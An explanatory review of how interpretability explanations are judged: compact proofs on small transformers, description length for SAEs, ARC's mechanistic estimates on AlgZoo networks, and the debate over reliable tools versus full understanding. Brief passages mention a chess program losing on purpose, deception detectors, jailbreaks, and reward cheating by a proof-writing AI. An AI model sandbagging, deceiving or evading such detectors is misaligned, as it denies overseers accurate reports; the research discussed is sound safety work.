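For example, the invented XOR network answers "true" when ½(p − q) + ½(r + s) is above ¼. A researcher who knows only about p and q can delete r and s, and the network still gets every answer right. In a proof, however, she has to allow for r and s each being either 0 or 1, the only values they take. When exactly one input is true, the first half of the formula is ½ and the second half can only add to it, so she can guarantee the answer "true". When the two inputs are the same, the first half is 0, but r = 1 would raise the output to ½, so she can't guarantee the answer "false". She can therefore prove only that the network is at least 50% accurate.

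Vague explanations do no better. Causal scrubbing could not penalise the claim that every detail of a network matters. A proof based on that claim gives a perfect guarantee, but it requires running the network on every input.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP. Each transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test every one.

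The model's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50. The order of the numbers and the path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

The researchers used these facts to shorten the proof step by step:

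1. **Replace mixed inputs with simpler ones.** The head averages what it copies, so 12 and 7 together can do no more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the model is right on inputs such as 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31, it must also be right on 12, 50, 7, 31. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
2. **Assume the worst order.** Because order has little effect, the researchers can do this without losing much. The number of cases now grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and would still grow with 64³ if the list were longer.
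3. **Group the small numbers.** Numbers far below the largest get very little attention. If the largest is 50, the researchers might treat all the other numbers up to 40 as one case, and assume that the head copies whichever of them would do the most damage. The number of cases now grows with 64².
4. **Simplify the attention scores.** The table of scores for every pair of numbers follows almost a single pattern, which depends on size. The researchers use that pattern and calculate a limit on the error from ignoring the rest.

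The table gives averages over the 151 models for some of the resulting proofs. The proofs in the last row limit the error in step 4 in a way that takes less compute, which avoids multiplying out the model's weight matrices.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 2 million | 70.2% |
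| Steps 1 to 4 | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Steps 1 to 4, with a cheaper error limit | 2 million | 31.6% |

Step 4 doesn't save any arithmetic in a model this small, but its cost would grow more slowly in some larger ones.

The guarantee gets weaker mainly because the proofs combine worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a model adds 0 to the right answer's score when a certain number is 5 and 10 when it is 6, while another part adds 10 when the number is 5 and 0 when it is 6. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only 0. If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on this number, they can add the second part's average contribution for each value of the number to the first part before taking any minimum. This raised the guarantee after step 3 from 35% to 70%.

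The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each model. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention scores fitted the single pattern more closely. Across all strategies, however, those using more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because they compressed the model more. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore have to be considered together.

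The proofs are more useful for longer lists. Running the model on every list of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. A proof based on steps 1 and 2 took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

A short proof shows understanding only of the facts it uses. Gross told Filan that the largest reduction in proof length requires knowing only that the model gets the answer by attending to a single number. A researcher could write that proof without knowing how the head finds the largest number.

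### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was what the researchers call structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and removing the main patterns from each matrix leaves small numbers that look random. These mostly cancel in the real model, but the researchers couldn't prove this without multiplying out the matrices, which they were trying to avoid. Assuming the worst case instead gave a limit on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

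For example, if 100 errors are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random, their sum is typically about 1 in size, but it could be as large as 10. If the model's right answer leads by 5 points, such errors will almost never change it, yet a proof has to allow for the possibility that they will.

Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts as a poison. Biologists don't usually demand this of an explanation. A researcher could have a correct account of how a model works, to a stated level of detail, and still be unable to prove that the remaining details are harmless.

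### Adding around a circle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to an MLP in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Their networks do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 positions, 40 + 30 gives 11.

Researchers already had two accounts of how networks do this. Both begin by placing the two numbers, a and b, on a circle. In the "clock" account, the network then adds their angles. In the "pizza" account, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) introduced, it averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average falls in. The accounts predict different scores for a possible answer c, where k sets how fast the angle changes:

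clock score: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza score: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre.

Neither account explained how the MLP works. Earlier researchers had checked what it does by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates an integral that gives the score the network needs. This let them bound the error for all inputs at once, using arithmetic that grows only in proportion to the network's size.

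The actual error of the approximation was 3 to 5%, but the proof could only guarantee an upper limit of 48 to 70%, depending on k. Any limit below 100% shows that the account has captured something. The researchers attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding, because they don't know why rectangles that are too large in one place make up for those that are too small in another. Gross said that whenever he got stuck while shortening a proof, he found something about the network he hadn't understood.

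The team also found that the clock formula fitted the scores of a supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did. They traced this to weaker signals at twice the main frequency, which help when the two points are on opposite sides. However, they discovered this by fitting the formulas, not by comparing proofs.

### Proofs that separated rival accounts

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival accounts directly. They studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs.

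In one earlier account, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In the other, each neuron tracks a family of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and the neurons together narrow down the answer. Wu and colleagues concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but wrong about how the neurons work together. They proposed a third account, in which the neurons form sets, and each set's combined score for an answer depends only on how that answer relates to the correct one.

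To turn an account into a proof, they build an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. Under the new account, one run of the idealised network is enough to calculate the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

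The researchers trained 100 networks. The account based on families guaranteed only a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network, and the matrix account was too incomplete to give a useful guarantee. The new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run the network on every pair. For about half of the 100 networks, it gave almost no guarantee. The researchers examined these failures and found that many of the networks didn't follow the new account, although all the networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts described.

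Causal interventions had not distinguished between the accounts in this way. The researchers who proposed the families had used interventions to support their account, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, the results again favored it.

The score of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to write the proof for their rivals' account themselves. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They think a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one is not good evidence against it.

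### Guarantees for circuits

In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed that researchers use compact proofs to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation, regardless of how they found it. At about the same time, Gross was advising a project on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained jointly on the activations of all of a model's layers. An explanation based on a crosscoder assumes that the crosscoder's features don't interact in complicated ways, and a proof would have to put a bound on those interactions. Gross expected the resulting guarantees for a language model to be worthless, but he hoped the largest error terms would show which interactions were missing from the explanation.

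*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves a different kind of claim, that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. The researchers join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. They then use an automated verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every slightly altered version of an image. They find the circuit by removing components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

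On networks that recognise handwritten digits, 19% of the circuits found by testing sampled images stayed within the limit for all such alterations, compared with all of the circuits found with the verifier. The verifier's circuits were slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

They also proved that this kind of search can stop too early. For instance, a circuit that combines x₂, x₁ and x₁ by XOR outputs x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues identified conditions under which the search cannot leave such a removable group behind.

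These guarantees rule out circuits that match the network only on the images tested. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because the verifier does all the checking and nobody has to know what the circuit's parts do.

### Scale, readability and the choice of guarantee

All these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model. Gross and colleagues reply that proofs are hard to scale largely because interpretability is hard to scale. This is only partly convincing, because structureless noise can ruin a guarantee even when the explanation is right. Gross was more pessimistic when he spoke to Filan. He didn't expect useful proofs about large models as developers now train them, beyond running the model on the inputs and merging a few near-duplicates. He thought proofs might become possible if developers retrained a model to fit a partial explanation of it. He also favours replacing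 strict proofs of the noisy parts with estimates based on sampling or on assumptions about randomness.

Gross said current interpretability is "horrible" by the strict standard of compact proofs. But he thinks full proofs are meant to provide certainty that a model will never behave in a particular way, and that many interpretability researchers don't need this certainty.

A compact proof may also be unintelligible. Even the short proofs for the largest-number task involve millions of arithmetic operations, which nobody would read. People can understand only the written argument and the facts about the model that make it work. Unintelligibility becomes more of a problem if computers find the proofs. Gross hopes that researchers could train an AI system to produce compact proofs about other models, since it would be hard for the system to get a good score by cheating. He accepts that a person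 might read such a proof and learn nothing, but replies that it would at least show that a short explanation exists, which leaves only the problem of translating it into terms that people can grasp. However, nobody has the understanding that the proof is supposed to measure until someone translates it.

Finally, a guarantee about accuracy may not cover the behaviour that matters. In the largest-number task, the head doesn't reliably copy numbers below about 7, and the models tend to do badly when the largest number is very small. These cases make up only about 0.01% of inputs, so a proof could guarantee 99.9% accuracy while ignoring them. A model that behaves dangerously on rare inputs could get an excellent score in the same way.

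Gross and colleagues point out that their method works for any formally defined property and can give rare inputs more weight, though Gross warns that the guarantees may then be much weaker. For safety, he suggests starting with a crude property, such as whether another AI model judges the output to be safe. He doesn't think anyone should treat this as a definition of safety. He hopes that a short enough proof would reveal which parts of the model produce safe-looking outputs, and that people could then see whether the outputs are actually safe, though they would need to be able to understand the proof.

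## Measuring understanding by surprise and by estimates made without sampling

A compact proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Two other approaches are less strict. One measures how many bits an explanation saves, and the other tests whether researchers can use the explanation to estimate a model's performance without running the model on sampled inputs.

### Explanation as compression

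Someone can send a friend the even numbers up to 2,000 by listing all thousand of them or by stating the rule. The rule is shorter because it captures the pattern. The minimum description length principle generalises this to choosing, among descriptions that are accurate enough, the one that takes the fewest bits.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this principle to choosing SAEs. A researcher could use an SAE to send a model's activations by sending the dictionary once and then, for each token, saying which features are active and how strongly. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about:

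L × (B + log₂ D)

Making an SAE sparser lowers L, but the SAE then usually needs a larger dictionary to stay as accurate, which raises log₂ D. The table compares three ways of sending GPT-2's activations, using 7 bits for each strength.

| What the researcher sends for each token | Bits per token |
| --- | --- |
| 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| All 768 numbers in the activation | 5,376 |
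| One entry from a dictionary that lists every possible 128-token text | 2,006 |

(The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favors the SAE, since its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose none.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that occur in several digits.

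Description length can also help decide when a feature should split. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE could learn just these two, or it could learn "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is always sparser, here averaging 0.19 active features per token instead of 0.20, but it takes 0.95 bits per token instead of 0.94. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the three-feature version would take fewer bits.

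A compressed file is short but unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can interpret each feature separately. Even then, a short description of the activations may miss the mechanism, and the researchers don't guarantee that an SAE's features are the "true" factors behind the activations. The description may rely on patterns that come from the text, as in random networks, and it has to include information that the model no longer uses, such as the phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. It also doesn't cover what later layers do with the activations.

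### Deducing how well a model performs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead applies the idea of compression to a model's performance. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), explaining a trained model means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it does its task. Researchers deduce this estimate from the model's weights and structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

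In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer illustrates the difference by asking what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 of them at random and finds that 60 do. A sampling estimate would be 60%. A mechanistic estimate might start from 50%, because there is no evident reason for an even count to be more common than an odd one, and then correct only for the 100 numbers checked, which would leave it at almost exactly 50%. To move further, the estimator would need a reason to expect that more than half of the unchecked numbers also have an even number of prime factors.

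Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate can rely on the assumption that the unexplained parts of a model have no pattern until someone points one out. Small errors can then be treated as mostly cancelling out. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) reports that such an estimate came much closer than the proofs to the true accuracy of a model that Gross and colleagues had studied. But the estimate may be wrong if there is a pattern nobody noticed.

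ARC scores these estimates in two ways. One compares their error with that of random sampling, using the same amount of compute. If a model is 95.3% accurate, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its error is no larger with the compute needed for those 10,000 runs. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the model.

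The other score, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit. ARC adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation's surprise counts the things researchers had to check that could have turned out otherwise. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

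| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The circuit's last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing about it makes each "true" less surprising. The full explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always output opposite values, so one of them is always true. ARC built the circuit by generating one half at random and adding its exact opposite, so there was no simpler explanation to find.

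ARC considers a trained model fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ randomly chosen networks would do as well, training supplied 40 bits. An explanation with 100 bits of surprise would then involve more coincidence than training can account for, so there should be a better explanation.

These counts depend on what the researchers treat as possible. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND was the only alternative and both were equally likely. It would count as more if the designer could have chosen from a longer list of gates.

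### A network with ten parameters

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has most closely studied a family that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y, so its task is to pick the smaller. ARC used its analysis of this network to build a simpler version by hand, which is always right. After reading x, its neurons hold p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), so that p − q = x. After reading y, they hold:

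p′ = max(0, y − p + q) = max(0, y − x)

q′ = max(0, p − q − y) = max(0, x − y)

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, which equals y − x, and the score for the second is x − y. If x = 3 and y = 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights are less tidy. The network's score for the second position minus its score for the first is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input (x, y) falls in. The line x = y, where the right answer changes, runs through two of these regions. In those two, a and b have to be almost equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048). In each of the other four, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one.

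The network therefore goes wrong only in two thin wedges beside the line x = y. They cover about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of all directions in the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

Nearly all the surprise lies in what ARC had to check:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten parameters, and for whether each of the four weights that connect the neurons to each other is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
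- **4 bits** for whether a or b is larger in each of four regions.
- **22 bits** for the near-equality of a and b in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about as many bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal to reach this accuracy. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding, but it judged the two amounts to be similar without measuring the optimisation separately.

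### Where the method stops working

Checking every region works for the smallest network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The next network ARC analysed has four neurons and 32 parameters, and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network, though they are less sure than they were about the smallest one. They also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

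The third network has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and has an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out approximately what five of its neurons hold after each step (counting any maximum below zero as zero):

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far, minus the latest number.
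- Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same as neuron 7, except that neuron 6 leaves out the second-latest number when taking the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest.

For this task, it helps to find the maximum of the sequence with one number left out. The maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives 9. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one.

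This looks like success by the usual standards of interpretability, because ARC deduced the roles of several neurons from the weights and used what it learned to build a network that works better. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons to form all ten of these maximums, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the task differently. Most of its other 11 neurons have many connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its own design. The hand-built network is what Craver calls a how-possibly model.

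The partial account also doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. A researcher who assumed the network carries out the intended algorithm perfectly would estimate 100% and be off by 4.7 percentage points. Testing the network on about 20 random inputs would typically give an equally good estimate. An account can therefore be right about several parts of a system, and help people build a better one, while leaving out most of what determines the original's performance.

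### Whether anyone has met the challenge

When ARC published AlgZoo in January 2026, it challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. Some readers soon described more of the network, including one who could predict the activations of four neurons almost perfectly from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. He found this mostly by observing the activations, though, and called it far from a complete explanation.

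A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) later made a stronger claim. He said he had computed the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure he got from sampling. His code was private, and the summary he posted did not compare the method's error and compute with those of sampling, which the challenge requires. The exact match is also suspicious, because a figure from sampling would need tens of billions of inputs to be reliable to six decimal places. The two figures may have come from the same inputs.

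In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks in the sense it was aiming for, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". ARC wants methods that scale, so its hand analysis of the ten-parameter network would not be enough. In August 2026, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gave a talk called *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Its abstract still describes such models as uninterpreted and says that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult, so the challenge appears to have been open then.

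### The matching sampling principle

ARC's wider conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic method that estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The conjecture assumes that the method receives suitable advice about the network's structure.

Neyman and colleagues (2025), in *ARC progress update*, explain why they believe this using the example of a circuit that has 100 inputs and outputs "true" 49% of the time instead of the expected 50%. It takes about 10,000 samples to notice the difference. But if only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the advice points this out, the method can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations of those ten, even if nothing explains why each combination gives the output it does.

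Knowing a model's structure helps most with estimating the probability of rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could observe such an event by sampling whole runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them.

If the conjecture put no limits on the advice, the advice could simply state the answer, a problem similar to the one with Sutter and colleagues' lookup tables. ARC therefore requires the advice to be no longer than the description of the network and to help with a question chosen at random from a large family.

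The newest published result, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), concerns untrained MLPs with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's mean, variances and correlations, along with further quantities that measure how far it departs from a bell curve. The mean at the last layer is the estimate.

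They proved that, for small enough errors and wide enough networks of a fixed depth, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used a more common kind. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

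The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, its typical error was under 30% for events expected only once in 100 times that many samples. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers counted arithmetic operations and did not optimise the code.

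ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is harder, is to update the advice as training changes the network. The method relies on distributions staying close to a bell curve, but training can make specific departures from that curve important. In his October 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that he and a colleague had tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small trained transformers. Methods that search for inputs that produce those outputs did better than methods that model the activations.

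Even the base case, estimation on random networks, is unfinished. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd are offering more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimates, and AIcrowd announced an increase in network depth from 8 layers to 32 in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

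### Estimates that nobody can read

One objection is that a good estimate doesn't require any person to understand the network. Neyman and colleagues expect that the advice for a real model could be as large as the model and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it, not a person. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for this.

According to Christiano, an explanation of a chess program should let researchers predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing many games would. If the program sometimes loses on purpose, the estimated chance of winning should fall in those games. But people would not learn from the explanation that the program isn't trying, or what the rules of chess are.

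If mechanistic understanding requires an account of the mechanism that people can use, an estimate made without sampling does not provide it. A researcher can follow every step of the method by Wu and colleagues and get an accurate answer for a particular random network without learning what any neuron in it does. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

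Matching sampling is therefore not sufficient for understanding, but it can still be a useful test of a proposed explanation. A person can follow ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network, and the analysis predicts the error rate. The five decoded neurons of the 432-parameter network are just as easy to follow, but the test shows how much they leave unexplained.

### Whether the standard is too strict

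ARC thinks researchers will probably have to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand a large one. This is its reply to the concern that a standard nobody can meet for 432 parameters may be useless for models with billions. ARC intends matching sampling as an easier intermediate target.

That is a good argument for working on small networks if the goal is full understanding. It is less helpful to someone choosing between two partial accounts of a large model, because both would probably do far worse than sampling. In surprise accounting, partial progress can in principle lower the total surprise, but the reduction may be very small. In the circuit example, noticing the pattern of NOT gates was an essential step towards the full explanation, yet it lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

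The standard is also stricter than many questions about a model require. A researcher can work out what neuron 7 holds without estimating the network's accuracy. She can test her answer by changing the neuron's value and predicting what happens next, even if she doesn't understand the other neurons.

Christiano thinks finding explanations is less likely than not to be practical for neural networks, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He considers the attempt worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, and because ARC might find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach will fail.

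## Whether safety uses need understanding or only reliable tools

Researchers may never fully explain large models, so they have to decide how much safety work they can do without full explanations. Some think reliable tools are enough. Others doubt that anyone can keep relying on a tool without knowing why it works.

The largest laboratories have recently moved towards tools. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had mainly aimed to understand models fully, now concentrates more on work likely to help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

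### The case for reliable tools

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers have already done useful safety work with only a partial understanding of models.
2. Complete reverse-engineering is out of reach.
3. A tool can earn trust through its track record, even if nobody can explain it.

The main example of partial understanding is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind suggests such work succeeds because networks contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but little on the rest, and the team is willing to ignore the long tail or put limits on its effects. The Sonnet case only partly supports this explanation, because it remained unclear what the rate of misconduct after steering measured.

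Google DeepMind's team lists several obstacles to reverse-engineering models. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, models compensate for ablations, and the growing use of AI agents complicates the behaviour that needs explaining. The team doesn't rule out success and regards the attempt as one bet among several.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights into a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

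This is a good reason to distrust short summaries of a whole model, but it also applies to representation engineering, the alternative they favour. That method finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them without tracing circuits. A direction for honesty is also a summary, and it could fail in the same unusual cases. The argument from size is weaker when the question is narrow, such as why a model refuses one kind of request.

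They also argue that mechanistic research has produced almost nothing of lasting use. For example, a 2023 DeepMind project spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has led to many improvements. For instance, discovering the attention heads that continue repeated sequences led to better designs for another kind of language model. This answers the charge of uselessness, but the discovery improved what models can do, not their safety.

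Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defends the third premise in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks that nobody should expect any branch of safety research to provide certainty that a model isn't deceptive, and that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards.

A track record can give precise evidence of a tool's reliability. If a detector catches all of 300 lies chosen at random, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a detector that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies to future lies only if they come from the same source as the 300.

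### The case for understanding

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) challenges that assumption. Gao expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. He compares relying on unexplained methods to fixing faulty software by changing settings until it works, without knowing what might bring the fault back. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

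Nanda gives a good example of this, although he favours the pragmatic approach. In his interview with Wiblin, he said that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge mostly suppress it instead of removing it. So if a developer publishes the weights, other people can restore the knowledge fairly easily. A developer who knows this can predict that such a method will fail once the weights are public, even if it has passed every test so far.

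Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, only by trial and error. He suggested that if developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

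That goal is closer to a reliable tool than to the full understanding Gao wants. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI scan shows which brain areas are active without tracing a thought from neuron to neuron.

A commenter on Gao's essay objects that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't help, because hidden structure elsewhere could invalidate the answer. The commenter had once hoped that people could make such answers fairly robust without proving them, but became less optimistic after seeing how parts of a model compensate for or counteract one another. If researchers settle for less, the commenter sees little reason to call their work ambitious.

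Gao's evidence that the ambitious approach is progressing comes from models he and his colleagues trained to have sparse connections. In these models, circuits for behaviours about as complex as the Mary-and-John task need only around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The original Mary-and-John circuit had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao acknowledges that training a new model to be easy to interpret is different from interpreting an existing one. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests he and others can devise.

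The commenter's objection is convincing against complete understanding, but it doesn't rule out a correct account of one behaviour at a stated level of detail. It does mean such an account can't guarantee the behaviour will never change. Another commenter asks whether researchers might find explanations that each hold for only one region of the possible inputs, with none that covers them all. Understanding would then be limited in much the same way as a track record, unless the researchers also knew where each region ended.

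In response to the claim about future models, Google DeepMind argues that if the first truly dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models. If they don't, nearly all experimental safety research will be less useful, including much of the work on mechanisms.

### What medicine suggests about extrapolation

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Companies sold aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists began using lithium for mania around 1949 and still disagree about how it works. In both cases, doctors could see whether patients got better, and new patients were similar to earlier ones.

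Relying on a partly understood mechanism can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people recovering from heart attacks, because such heartbeats can precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large randomised trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that, to establish that a treatment causes an effect, scientists normally need evidence both that the treatment makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects the two. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule out other sources of a correlation, while evidence of a difference in outcome helps rule out the possibility that another mechanism cancels the effect. On a weaker reading of the thesis, scientists need evidence that a mechanism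 exists but not a full description of it. Critics think that a good randomised trial can be enough.

This dispute matters less for claims about the model that researchers tested, because they can run it repeatedly with and without an intervention. Applying the result to a different model is a bigger problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied the corresponding problem in biology. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on food, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was the better guide to humans. If they had to know the whole human mechanism first, they wouldn't need the animals. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

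His solution is to compare species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful because any earlier difference that matters should affect them too. Rats, mice and humans all convert aflatoxin into a harmful form, but mice neutralise that form much better. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and toxicologists can conclude this without knowing every step in any of the three species.

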